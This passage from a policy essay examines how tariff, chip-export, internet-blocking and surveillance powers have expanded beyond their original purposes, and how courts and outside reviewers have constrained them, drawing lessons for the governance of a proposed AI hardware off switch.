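Supporters of the tariffs made the serious point that IEEPA plainly lets a president ban imports altogether, so it seems odd that he can't take the milder step of taxing them. The majority answered that raising revenue is a different kind of power from blocking trade. That answer is also persuasive on practical grounds, because a ban costs the government money and annoys voters, while a tariff gives it an income that it will want to keep.

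Roberts also noted that, on the government's view, only a veto-proof majority in Congress could have stopped the president. The majorities that voted to end the border emergency in 2019 were too small to override a veto. The importers in this case did not need a vote in Congress because a court ruling was enough.

The ruling left most of IEEPA unchanged. The justices did not decide whether a trade deficit can be an emergency or how far the power to regulate imports extends. In August 2026 the trade court allowed the president to use the same law to end duty-free entry for low-value parcels, according to Law360's *Trade Court Fine With Trump Ending De Minimis Tariff Break*.

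It also came late. Two lower courts had ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their own decisions, so the government kept collecting them (Congressional Research Service, 2026). By February 2026 importers had paid an estimated $165 billion or more (Buchanan, Simeone and Mayer, 2026, *How Cos. Can Fight Consumers' Tariff Refund Class Actions*). The customs agency had returned $126 billion by early October, and a judge thought that most of those who had not claimed were small importers put off by the cost or unaware of the refund scheme (Mondaq, 2026, *Tariff Recovery Litigation*). In November the government was still arguing that the trade court had no authority to order refunds for every importer (Moroses, 2026, *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ*).

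### What happened after 150 days

Within hours of the ruling, President Trump turned to Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. It lets a president respond to serious balance-of-payments problems with a tariff of up to 15% for up to 150 days, after which only Congress can extend it. No president had used this standby power in 52 years (Glick, *New U.S. Tariffs Replace Expiring Section 122 Tariffs*, 2026). Trump set the tariff at 10% from 24 February. He said he would raise it to the maximum, but the official rate never changed (Anadolu, *Why Trump’s temporary global tariffs are expiring and what comes next*, 2026).

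Importers challenged this tariff too. The trade court ruled against it by two votes to one on 7 May, in a decision that The Procurement Lawyer's *IEEPA Tariffs Struck Down, Replacement Tariffs Expired* (2026) describes as narrow. An appeals court suspended the ruling, and on 11 June it let the government keep collecting the tariff while the case continued (ABC News' *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now* (2026)). Congress did not vote to extend the tariff, so it expired on 24 July, before the courts had settled whether it was legal. The two sides were still arguing that question in September.

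But the government imposed new tariffs the same day under Section 301 of the same Act, which covers unfair foreign trade practices. It accused 60 trading partners of failing to keep out goods made with forced labour. Mondaq's *New Section 301 Tariffs Demonstrate Rededication To U.S. Trade Policy* (2026) reports that these partners supply more than 99% of American imports and that the new rates were mostly 10% or 12.5%. Section 301 sets no maximum rate. Its tariffs lapse after four years, but one request from an industry that benefits keeps them in force while the government reviews them.

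The 150-day limit achieved slightly more than a change of paperwork. Customs revenue fell from a peak of $31.4 billion in October 2025 to $22 billion in March 2026 (Wiseman, 2026, *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*). Other tariffs contributed to both figures, but the lower rates under Section 122 probably explain much of the fall. Section 301 also requires an investigation and published findings, which give opponents something specific to challenge. Four small businesses and 25 states have sued (Knauth, 2026, *US trade court probes Trump's 'forced labor' tariffs*), and in late October they were still arguing that the findings did not meet the law's requirements.

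### Chip exports and a share of the revenue

American controls on AI chips began with a concern about armed forces. For years, exporters of many ordinary computer products needed a licence for China only if they knew the buyer had a military purpose. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for any chip above set performance levels, for any Chinese buyer. The department had a reasonable argument, since officials could not tell whether a chip sold to a university would end up in a weapons laboratory.

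Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed slower versions that fell just below the limits. The department redrew the limits in October 2023 and extended the licensing rules to about 40 more countries, to stop Chinese buyers from obtaining chips through them. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced a rule that would have covered almost the whole world, with exceptions for close allies. In little more than two years, a control on one country's purchases had grown into a system for distributing computing power. The Trump administration abandoned the worldwide rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it, though no court or expiry date had forced it to.

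The purpose then changed again. In April 2025 the government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, without a licence. That August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China a much stronger chip, the H200, if the government received 25%. The sales may keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, as supporters argued, but a payment does not reduce a military risk, and the security law gives no reason to charge for a licence if the chips are safe enough to sell.

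The written limits on such payments are unusually clear. The Constitution bans taxes on exports, and the 2018 export law bans fees for considering a licence application. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax on exports after a shoe exporter sued. Nvidia and AMD were the obvious companies to challenge the chip payments, but both had agreed to pay, and keeping 85% of the revenue was much better for them than having no sales. The 2018 law also shields most licensing decisions from ordinary judicial review, which would have made a challenge by anyone else even harder.

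In January 2026 the government required H200s bound for China to pass through the United States for testing and charged a 25% import tariff on them. This was legally safer because export taxes are banned, although the tariff has nearly the same effect on the sale.

### Where the limits held

| Limit | Wording | Who had reason to enforce it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA's exemption for informational materials | Specific list | Importers, TikTok and its users | Mostly held |
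| No mention of tariffs in IEEPA | Disputed | Importers and states | Held after a year |
| IEEPA's "unusual and extraordinary threat" | Vague | People under sanctions | Rarely restrained anyone |
| 150 days under Section 122 | Exact | Nobody needed to | Held, but new tariffs began the same day |
| SWIFT data only for terrorism cases | Fairly specific | EU overseers | Hard for outsiders to check |
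| Bans on export taxes and licence fees | Specific | Companies that preferred to pay | Avoided |

Precise wording helped in most of these cases, because a judge can decide whether a video is informational material without assessing a threat to the nation. It was not enough for chip exports, because there was no one who would lose by the breach and could sue. Bank customers whose payments the Treasury searched had a different problem, since they did not know about the searches until a newspaper reported them.

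Companies would probably sue over some abuses of an AI off switch but not others. A company with billions of dollars of idle hardware would certainly sue over an unjustified halt. But if the bodies controlling the switch could license companies one at a time, a company might quietly accept improper conditions, as Nvidia did, to keep its machines running. Buterin's identical signatures would prevent such deals with single companies, though a body could still threaten to stop everyone's hardware unless governments made concessions.

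Courts would also have to act faster than they did over tariffs. The government can refund a tax with interest, but nobody can restore a year of halted research or undo a catastrophe if a judge wrongly orders the hardware restarted. It is also unclear which court would hear the case. The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) argues that domestic courts must restrain tariffs now that the World Trade Organization can no longer reliably do so. Three international bodies might claim immunity from domestic courts, so their treaty would need to name a court and specify who may bring a case.

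The treaty would also need a rule against substituting one legal authority for another. Section 122 ended on schedule, but nothing in it prevented the president from using another statute that same morning. For an off switch, the rule could bar member states from using the same chip mechanism under any other law once the mandate had ended. Governments could still repeal the rule, but they would have to do so openly, and until then chip owners would have a specific rule to enforce in court.

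## How internet blocking and shutdowns spread to new uses

Internet providers are chokepoints, like the banks and chip makers through which governments enforce sanctions. A government can order broadband and mobile companies to block one website or cut off a whole region. Blocking one site resembles refusing an AI licence to one company, while a regional shutdown is closer to Buterin's identical signatures because it affects everyone in the area. Officials have extended both kinds of control well beyond their first uses.

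### How providers block traffic

To open a website, a phone looks up the site's numerical address, or IP address, in the domain name system (DNS), then sends a request to it. An internet provider can interfere with the lookup, the address or the request.

A provider can block the lookup cheaply by having its DNS server give a false answer or none, but users can get round this by choosing another server. Blocking the address is harder to evade because the provider discards all traffic to that address. However, thousands of unrelated sites can share one address, and blocking it makes them all unreachable.

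Providers can also install equipment that reads the part of a request that names the site, or the exact page if the connection is unencrypted. Inspecting all traffic closely takes a lot of resources, so censors often run a quick check on everything and examine only suspicious traffic in detail, according to *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025). Filters still block some legitimate sites and miss some they are meant to block.

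A shutdown needs much less precision. An official sends an order to the phone and internet companies, whose licences usually oblige them to obey. Their engineers switch off mobile data, slow it until it is useless, or withdraw the routes through which other networks reach them. The legal basis varies widely. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), the latest yearly count of shutdowns from the digital rights group Access Now, describes a police minister in Papua New Guinea who shut down Facebook for two days under a national security law. Panama cut off internet access in one province for nearly two weeks during a state of emergency.

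### What outsiders can measure

Governments often do not announce blocks, so researchers have to detect them. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) publishes an app that volunteers run on their phones and computers. The app tries to open a list of websites while a server elsewhere tries the same ones. OONI then compares the DNS answers, connections and pages from the two. It records any suspicious difference as an anomaly, and confirms a block only when it finds clear evidence, such as an official blocking notice.

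Some anomalies are false alarms, because a site may be faulty or send different pages to different countries. OONI also needs volunteers in the right places, and they cannot send results during a complete shutdown. To detect complete shutdowns, researchers use projects such as IODA, run from the Georgia Institute of Technology, which checks from outside a country whether its networks still announce routes and answer test messages. IODA can detect when a whole country goes offline but may miss a shutdown that affects only one district or only mobile phones.

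Neither method shows who gave an order. Meduza's *Moscow and St. Petersburg residents report disruptions to mobile and home internet* (2026) describes outages that people in the two cities reported on 23 November 2026, which peaked at about eight in the morning and had no known cause. Officials had been restricting mobile service in Moscow for months, so an order was plausible, but a fault would have looked similar to users. The Internet Society (2026), a non-profit that promotes internet access, says deliberate disruptions are becoming harder to tell from other kinds.

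### Filters built for child abuse images

In 2004 BT, then Britain's largest internet provider, introduced a filter known as Cleanfeed to block child abuse images on pages listed by a charity, the Internet Watch Foundation. The filter diverted traffic for suspect IP addresses to a second system, which blocked only the listed pages. This was far more precise than blocking entire addresses. But in 2008, when the charity listed a Wikipedia page showing an album cover, the diversion made many British readers appear to come from the same few addresses, which disrupted their editing of the site. The charity reversed its decision within days.

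BT had introduced the filter voluntarily, and no statute confined it to one use. In 2011 film studios asked the High Court to make BT use it against Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. The studios relied on a copyright law that already allowed such orders against internet providers. BT warned that more requests would follow, but the judge ordered the block, partly because BT already had the technology and the cost would be modest. More requests followed, including one against The Pirate Bay the next year.

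In 2014 the same judge extended blocking to sites selling counterfeit goods. No statute provided for such orders in trade mark cases, so he relied on the court's general power to grant injunctions. He also said that future orders should contain a sunset clause, and suggested a term of two years. The clause was a good safeguard, but he introduced it ten years after BT built the filter.

Australian officials expanded blocking with much less scrutiny. A 1997 law requires phone and internet companies to give officials the help they reasonably need to enforce the law, but it does not mention blocking websites. The federal police began using it in 2011 to have providers block sites on an Interpol list of child abuse material, and the financial regulator later used it against investment fraud.

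In early 2013 the regulator asked providers to block an IP address used by a fraudulent site. This also blocked about 1,200 other sites, including that of the Melbourne Free University, which organised public lectures. The regulator later found that another request had affected about 250,000 sites, although it said nearly all of them had no substantial content. In 2015 a parliamentary committee reported that the staff responsible had not known that many sites could share an IP address. No judge had approved the requests, and the regulator published no list that might have revealed the mistake sooner.

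### Italy's thirty-minute blocks

Italy launched Piracy Shield in February 2024 in response to illegal streams of football matches. Copyright holders send an IP address or domain name to a platform run by AGCOM, the communications regulator, and internet providers must block it within 30 minutes. The deadline is short because a block is of little use once the match is over. Copyright holders must submit evidence, but neither AGCOM nor the providers check it before the block takes effect, according to *90th Minute*, by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues.

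That same month, a request led to a block on an address belonging to Cloudflare, an American company that delivers web pages for many customers, which made more than 40,000 sites unreachable from Italy. At the time, the platform had no procedure for lifting a block. In October a copyright holder reported an address that Google uses to deliver files, and providers blocked Google Drive and YouTube for several hours.

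AGCOM does not publish the list of blocked addresses and has reportedly rejected freedom of information requests for it. Sommese and colleagues worked from a leaked list, which they checked against two websites that report whether an address is blocked. By June 2025 they had confirmed blocks on 10,918 IP addresses, and 98.6% of those blocks were still in force. Providers had unblocked more than half of the domain names, but probably to free space on the platform, which had reached its technical limit. The blocks affected hundreds of legitimate sites.

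About two-thirds of the requests arrived on a Saturday or Sunday, when most matches take place. Blocks therefore often stayed in place for months after an emergency that lasted an afternoon. Some streamers had leased their IP addresses, so a block could affect whoever leased the address later. France's blocks expire after a set time, and Sommese and colleagues think this is probably why it has had fewer complaints about wrongful blocks. They did not test this, but an automatic end date would clearly have helped those in Italy who later leased blocked addresses.

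Instead, Italy widened the system. An October 2024 amendment allowed blocks on addresses used "predominantly" for illegal activity, without defining the word, and extended the blocking duty to foreign DNS services and virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to hide or reroute their traffic. It also let the owners of blocked sites appeal, but they first have to discover the block. In March 2025 AGCOM extended the system to films and television series.

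AGCOM fined Cloudflare €14.2 million for refusing to filter its DNS service, according to TorrentFreak's *Italy Fines Cloudflare €14 Million for Refusing to Block Pirate Sites*. A court in Rome upheld the fine in July 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Piracy Shield, il TAR estende i blocchi a VPN e DNS esteri* (2026) reports that the court held that Italy may give orders to providers anywhere in the world if the illegal streams are watched in Italy. Cloudflare said it would appeal, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield*.

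The system has defenders beyond the football league. According to TecnoAndroid's *Piracy Shield promosso da uno studio del Parlamento Europeo*, a study for the European Parliament praised its speed and its reliance on a single public authority, but criticised wrongful blocking and weak procedural protection. An AI off switch would face the same pressure for speed. If nobody can check an emergency order beforehand, it should at least expire soon unless someone justifies it.

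### Russia's blacklist and whitelist

Russia began its national blacklist in November 2012 under a law to protect children from images of abuse, instructions for making drugs and encouragement of suicide. From February 2014, a second law let the prosecutor general block calls for unauthorised protests without a court order. Within weeks, providers had blocked three opposition news sites and the blog of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

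In 2018 Russia tried to block the messaging app Telegram by IP address. It blocked millions of addresses belonging to Amazon and Google, which disrupted unrelated services, but Telegram mostly kept working. A 2019 law required internet providers to install state-controlled inspection equipment, which made later blocks more effective. Rosson and Anthonio list 11 platforms blocked nationwide by early 2026, including WhatsApp, YouTube and Signal.

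Mobile internet shutdowns spread across Russia from May 2025. Officials said they were protecting people from Ukrainian drones, which can use mobile networks. Rosson and Anthonio object that drones do not strictly need mobile internet and that many shutdowns occurred where no drones had attacked. Those shutdowns may still have been precautions that came before an attack or prevented one, but only the authorities know what warnings they had, so the official reason is almost impossible for outsiders to test.

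President Putin later signed a law requiring telecom companies to suspend service whenever the Federal Security Service (FSB) asks, according to Kyiv Independent's *Moscow residents turn to pagers, printed maps as Russia enforces internet 'whitelist'*. In March 2026, after a week of disruption in Moscow, the authorities introduced a "whitelist" of sites that remain available there during a shutdown, including state websites and pro-government media. Aktuálně.cz's *Ruský režim zavádí "bílé seznamy", lidem neočekávaně vypadává internet* reported that month that the government had not published the full list, and that Telegram and WhatsApp were not on it.

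By November the list had more than 900 services and was close to its technical limit, according to the newspaper Kommersant (2026). The digital ministry compiles the list from popular sites and officials' suggestions, with the agreement of the security agencies. These exemptions let people bank and order taxis during a shutdown, but they also make the shutdown easier for the government to maintain. The newspaper Vedomosti (2026) reported in late October that customers and businesses were adapting after three days of restrictions.

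Buterin expects an ordinary AI shutdown law to gain exemptions in this way, and Russia's experience supports him. Officials have a reason to hold back from a blanket shutdown only while it also harms them and their supporters. Once they can exempt banks, state media and favoured companies, they can use it selectively. The rule that every chip receives the same signature would therefore need as much protection as the signing keys.

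### The yearly counts

Access Now and its partners recorded at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025. Their corrected totals for earlier years are 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Their broad definition of a shutdown includes platform blocks, which rose from 58 in 2023 to 94 in 2025.

Of the shutdowns in 2025, 125 occurred during conflict and 64 during protests or political instability. Twelve were linked to elections and 11 to school exams, and some shutdowns fell into more than one category. Governments acknowledged only about a third of the shutdowns during protests, usually citing national security or public safety. Other official reasons included fighting immorality in Afghanistan and fighting misinformation and pornography in Papua New Guinea.

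Shutdown totals depend heavily on how researchers count. Access Now treats a whole exam period as one shutdown, so it counted 36 nationwide interruptions in Iraq and 16 more in Iraqi Kurdistan as six shutdowns. It had verified 17 shutdowns by Russian authorities within Russia, while the Na Svyazi project counted more than 11,900 outages there over seven months. South Asia Times' *Emboldened offenders, endangered communities* (2025) gives Access Now's original count of 296 shutdowns for 2024, to which Access Now later added eight. Better detection probably explains some of the long-term rise.

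The exam shutdowns are better evidence of function creep than the totals. Governments that could cut off the internet to deal with war or unrest now do so to stop teenagers cheating, although the whole population loses access. Syria has continued the practice since the fall of the Assad government. Buterin relies on shared disruption to restrain the holders of his switch, but these governments accept nationwide inconvenience for a minor benefit. His halt would be far more disruptive than two hours without internet, so the comparison weakens his argument but doesn't refute it.

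### What India's Supreme Court required

India has the most detailed legal safeguards of any country discussed here but one of the worst records. According to the Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026), it had the most shutdowns in that period, although nearly all were regional.

Rules made in 2017 allowed the top official in the national home department or a state home department to suspend service in a public emergency or in the interest of public safety. In urgent cases a lower-ranking official could act, but needed approval within 24 hours. A committee of senior officials then had five working days to review the order.

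In August 2019 the Indian government cut off communications in Jammu and Kashmir as it ended the region's special constitutional status. Anuradha Bhasin, a newspaper editor, challenged the restrictions. In January 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that governments must publish shutdown orders, that indefinite shutdowns are unlawful, and that each order must be necessary and proportionate. It also required a review committee to reassess continuing shutdowns every seven working days.

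The court told officials to review their own orders but did not require the government to restore service in Kashmir. When campaigners went back to the court in May 2020, it again left the decision to a committee of officials. Fast mobile internet returned only in February 2021, 18 months after the shutdown began.

Compliance elsewhere was poor. Human Rights Watch and India's Internet Freedom Foundation found that 18 of the 28 states shut down the internet at least once between 2020 and 2022, and that 11 of those 18 did not publish their orders as required. Of the 127 shutdowns they identified, 37 were meant to stop cheating in exams. It is hard to see an exam as a public emergency, and "public safety" covers one only if the term is read very broadly.

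In December 2021, a parliamentary committee similarly found that neither the telecommunications department nor the home ministry kept central records of shutdowns, and that the government had not studied whether shutdowns worked. It asked the government to define the grounds for a shutdown clearly and to include people from outside the government on the review committees. Without central records, Parliament could not tell how often states broke the court's rules.

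In late 2020 the Indian government limited each shutdown order to 15 days but not the number of consecutive orders. In 2023 the state of Manipur kept mobile internet off for about seven months, with a brief gap, by issuing one short order after another. El Salvador's government exploits the same weakness when it extends its emergency powers every month.

The number of shutdowns did not fall quickly after the ruling. Access Now counted 121 in India in 2019, 116 in 2023 and 65 in 2025, the lowest since 2017. The ruling may have contributed to the fall by giving lawyers published orders to challenge, but a fall that came years later could have many causes. India formally required end dates, publication and review, but the officials who imposed shutdowns also controlled publication and belonged to the same government as the reviewers, so they faced few consequences for breaking the rules.

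### ICANN's refusal

ICANN, a non-profit based in California, manages the domain name system's central list, which tells computers where to look for names ending in .com, .uk or .ru. If it removed .ru from the list, addresses with that ending would gradually stop working worldwide as stored copies of the entry expired.

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to disconnect Russian internet domains. It also asked ICANN to arrange the cancellation of security certificates for sites using those domains and to shut down some of the main DNS servers in Russia, according to the reply from ICANN's chief executive, Marby (2022). Marby expressed sympathy but refused. He said that ICANN mainly checks requests from authorised parties in the country concerned, and that global policies did not let it disconnect a domain on its own initiative (internetnews.me,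 *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains*, 2022). Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, quotes his statement that ICANN's mission excludes "restricting access against segments of the Internet – regardless of the provocations".

ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022) supported him, because they forbid ICANN to act outside its mission or to regulate the content of services that use internet names and addresses, except as the mission expressly allows. The board cannot change the mission without the approval of bodies representing internet companies, users and governments. Anyone harmed by a breach of the bylaws can also take ICANN before an independent panel.

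ICANN also had an interest in refusing Ukraine's request, because disconnecting one country at the request of another would have given many governments a reason to build a rival system. It didn't directly control the certificates or most of the servers either. The refusal therefore doesn't show that the wording of a mandate alone would restrain a body that wanted to act. But Ukraine's cause was popular and urgent, and a vaguer mandate would have made refusing much harder.

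Others tried to involve ICANN in policing content before and after Ukraine's request. *Regulating Online Content through the Internet Architecture* describes earlier contract terms, added at governments' request, that could lead companies selling domain names to police content. Domain Incite's *ICANN content policing power grab may be dead* reports that business and intellectual property groups later argued that ICANN could enforce content rules that domain name sellers had accepted voluntarily. That proposal stalled, partly because opponents could point to the ban in the bylaws.

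### Function creep and open changes of law

Function creep in the strict sense happens when officials or judges use an existing power for a new purpose without a new law. Australia's blocks and India's exam shutdowns are clear examples. Russia and Italy mostly expanded their systems through legislation, which opponents could at least see and contest.

| System | How its use widened | Safeguards |
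|---|---|---|
| Britain's filter | Court orders, under a copyright law and then a general power | Court approval, with end dates proposed in 2014 |
| Australia's blocks | Officials reinterpreted a 1997 law | None specific to blocking in 2013 |
| Italy's Piracy Shield | New law and decisions by the regulator | Appeals after a block, but no public list or clear end date |
| Russia's blacklist and shutdowns | Mostly new laws | Little independent review, and an unpublished whitelist |
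| India's shutdowns | Officials read "public safety" broadly | End dates, publication and review, but weak compliance |
| ICANN | Refused Ukraine's request | Narrow mandate and outside review, with no end date |

A legislature can pass a wider law even where a narrow mandate, such as ICANN's, has stopped officials from reinterpreting a power. Having the blocking equipment already in place also makes a wider law more tempting. In Britain, the existing filter was one reason the judge thought the Newzbin2 order reasonable, and Russia's inspection equipment made its later platform blocks more effective. Chips that check for signatures would have the same effect, because a government could put them to a new use without paying to build the mechanism.

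## What outside reviewers have found and changed

India's review committees did little to restrain internet shutdowns, partly because their members worked for the governments that ordered them. Outside reviewers have sometimes done better. Their influence seems to depend on whether they can see secret records, whether they can stop a measure or only report on it, who appoints and removes them, and whether review starts automatically.

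| Reviewer | Sees secret records | Can stop a measure | Who appoints and removes | When review starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US privacy board | Yes | No | President appoints with the Senate's consent, and has removed members | When the board chooses |
| US surveillance court | Yes, mainly what the government submits | Yes | Chief Justice picks sitting judges, whom the president cannot dismiss | Before surveillance begins |
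| British reviewer of terrorism laws | Yes | No | Home secretary appoints | Every year |
| British judicial commissioners | Yes | Yes | Prime minister appoints on senior judges' advice, and most removals need Parliament | Before most warrants take effect |
| Canadian emergency inquiry | Partly | No | Government appoints | After every emergency |
| Canadian courts | Partly | Yes, but often too late | Government appoints, and removal needs Parliament | When someone sues |

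### The US privacy board

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) in 2004 and made it an independent agency in 2007. The board can only give advice, and no more than three of its five members may belong to the same party.

The government has often taken the advice of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The board made 22 recommendations in its 2014 reports on telephone records and Section 702. In early 2016 it reported that officials, Congress or the surveillance court had at least partly adopted each one or had begun to. One recommendation led the NSA and the CIA to change how analysts search the content of Section 702 messages for information about an American. Analysts now had to write down facts beforehand showing that the search was likely to find foreign intelligence.

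That score overstates the board's influence, because the board was grading itself and the count gives minor and major proposals equal weight. Its most important proposal, to end the bulk collection of telephone records, succeeded only with the help of a leak, a court ruling and an expiry date. In 2023 the board, split three to two, made 19 more recommendations about Section 702. The most contested was that a court should approve the FBI's searches for information about Americans, which Congress declined to require in 2024.

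On 21 January 2025 the White House asked two Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, to resign within two days, then dismissed them when they did not, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). It also removed a third Democrat. That left only Beth Williams, a Republican, on a board that needs three members to start investigations or issue reports in its own name (Cato Institute, 2026).

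LeBlanc's six-year term was due to run until 2028, but the law does not expressly stop a president from dismissing board members, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). In May 2025, Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the board's design as a nonpartisan body of experts implied such a limit. The D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, suspended his ruling in July. It reasoned that Congress must state any limit on the president's removal power explicitly, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Firing of Federal Privacy Board Democrats Reinstated* reports.

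The appeals court then waited for the Supreme Court to decide *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission. In June 2026 the justices held that Congress cannot protect the leaders of agencies with significant executive power from dismissal without cause, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won't Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal*. That ruling may not apply to the privacy board, which only gives advice. At a hearing in November, the members' lawyer relied on the statute's history (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). Congress had moved the board out of the president's executive office and deleted a clause under which members served at the president's pleasure. These changes are good evidence that Congress wanted to protect the members, but they may not satisfy a court that requires the statute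 to say so expressly.

The board's staff kept working. In April 2026, the month Section 702 was due to expire, they published the PCLOB *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which lists Williams as the only member. A spokesperson said that rules the full board adopted in October 2024 allowed this, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

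### The surveillance court and its advisers

The US surveillance court is much stronger than the board on paper because it can refuse permission, but it usually hears only from the government. Between 1979 and 2012 it turned down 11 of nearly 34,000 applications, which critics took as proof that it approved almost anything. Walton, then its presiding judge, told the Senate in 2013 that the court's questions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of applications over three months. A count of refusals therefore understates the court's influence. But neither figure shows whether the judges asked the right questions, and the same court approved the bulk collection of telephone records.

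In 2014 the privacy board recommended that the court hear from independent lawyers as well. Congress agreed the next year, and the court must now appoint an adviser, known as an amicus curiae, when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds this inappropriate. The advisers come from a panel of people with security clearance, and the court itself selects the panel.

Outside advisers made a clear difference in 2018, after Congress required the FBI to record every term it used to search Section 702 data for Americans. The bureau proposed to record all its searches without marking which ones concerned Americans. The advisers argued that this did not meet the law, and Judge James Boasberg agreed. The government appealed and lost in 2019, and the FBI began to record searches for Americans separately and to write down its reasons before reading the messages found. Later debates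 about how often the FBI searches for Americans rely on counts that this ruling made possible.

More recently, an adviser warned that checks on foreigners who want to travel to the United States could reveal the names of Americans in the files, and the court limited when the NSA may share those names, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026). The post raises the concern that the limits may go too far, because an American's name could matter if a traveller has ties to drug smuggling. People will disagree about whether a review has made a power less dangerous or less useful.

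The advisers can't appeal a ruling themselves, and they depend on the government for facts. If officials misdescribe a programme, an adviser may argue well but from the wrong facts.

### Britain's reviewer and its double lock

Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation is usually a senior barrister who works part-time. The reviewer reports every year, and the home secretary must lay the report before Parliament.

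Reporting had limited effect on a police power to stop and search people without suspicion. Police could use it only in authorised areas and for up to 28 days at a time, but they kept all of Greater London under successive authorisations from 2001. They made more than 200,000 such searches nationally in 2008–09. Lord Carlile, the reviewer at the time, repeatedly criticised the overuse, but the government withdrew the power only after the European Court of Human Rights ruled against it in 2010.

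His successor, David Anderson, had more success. In *A Question of Trust* (2015), he made 124 recommendations on surveillance, including that judges rather than ministers should issue most warrants. The Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 adopted a compromise called the "double lock". A minister signs a warrant, and a judicial commissioner, who must be a current or former senior judge, must approve it before it takes effect.

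In an urgent case, a warrant can take effect with only the minister's signature, but a commissioner must decide within three working days whether to approve it. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant ends, and the commissioner can order officials to destroy what they collected. This is a useful model for an AI off switch because it allows immediate action without letting an unreviewed order continue. The off switch would need a shorter deadline, since a worldwide halt could do great damage in three days.

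Counts of accepted recommendations are an especially unhelpful measure of reviewers' influence in Britain. In 2016 Anderson reviewed the agencies' bulk surveillance powers and made one recommendation, for a panel of technical experts. The government accepted it, so the adoption rate was 100%, but the proposal required very little of the government and his report helped it defend the powers.

### Canada's compulsory inquiry

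Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 requires the government to set up an inquiry after every emergency it declares. The government first used the Act on 14 February 2022, after truckers and others protesting against Covid rules blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. During the nine-day emergency, the government banned some assemblies and told banks to freeze certain accounts.

The inquiry, led by the appeal judge Paul Rouleau, examined more than 85,000 documents, heard 76 witnesses and reported in under 300 days (Public Order Emergency Commission, 2023). Rouleau concluded that the Cabinet had reasonable grounds to declare the emergency, but said that he did not find the factual basis overwhelming and that reasonable people could disagree with him (CPAC, *The Commission's Report*).

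The Federal Court ruled against the Canadian government in January 2024, and the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld that decision in *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026).

The judges disagreed with Rouleau mainly over the meaning of "threats to the security of Canada". The Act requires such threats for this kind of emergency and takes its definition of them from the law governing the country's intelligence service. The relevant part of that definition requires serious violence, or the threat of it, for a political, religious or ideological aim. The intelligence service had found no such threat. The judges held that serious violence against people means at least bodily harm, and that economic losses from a blockade are not serious violence against property. They warned that the government's reading would let officials use the Act against all kinds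 of protests that block a railway or pipeline.

Rouleau recommended removing the borrowed definition from the Act because it could cause confusion. The judges replied, in effect, that Parliament had chosen those words on purpose and could change them. A reviewer asked to improve a law may see a defect in a narrow definition that a court would enforce as a limit.

The court also found that the government had not shown that ordinary laws were inadequate, and that the measures infringed freedom of expression and the right against unreasonable searches. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) notes that judges have usually deferred to governments in emergencies, so the ruling is a significant exception. But the people affected waited nearly four years for it, and it isn't final. Juno News' *Supreme Court to hear Ottawa's Emergencies Act appeal* reports that in October 2026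 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal and cross-appeals from two civil liberties groups.

The inquiry approved the use of the Act, but it also helped the people challenging that use in court. The government had given Rouleau part of the advice given to the Cabinet, which it said was the fourth such disclosure since Canada was founded in 1867. The civil liberties groups then submitted some of the inquiry's documents to the court, over the government's objection. These documents covered the advice to the prime minister, the police plans and the intelligence assessment.

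Rouleau made 56 recommendations, 22 of them about the Act. He asked the Government of Canada to list which ones it accepted and give a timetable, but its 2024 response has no such list, so there is no reliable count of how many it adopted. The government "agrees" with many of them in general terms, but it clearly refused to guarantee a future commissioner a say in the inquiry's terms or the same access to Cabinet papers.

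### Capture, starvation and borrowed approval

Reviewers may come to share the outlook of the officials they deal with every week, particularly if they depend on those officials for access or hope for another term. Such capture is hard to prove, because a captured reviewer and an honest one who finds little wrong will write similar reports. Limiting reviewers to a single long term removes one reason to please whoever appoints them. Judges on the US surveillance court serve for up to seven years and cannot be reappointed, whereas in Britain the minister whose department is under review can give the reviewer a second term.

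A government can also weaken a reviewer by depriving it of money or members. Fixed terms are the usual safeguard, but LeBlanc's six-year term gave him little protection. How well a term protects a reviewer depends on the rules for removal, and after *Slaughter*, Congress may be unable to restrict removal strongly for bodies with executive power. Britain's commissioners are safer because a prime minister who wants to remove one must normally win a vote in both houses of Parliament.

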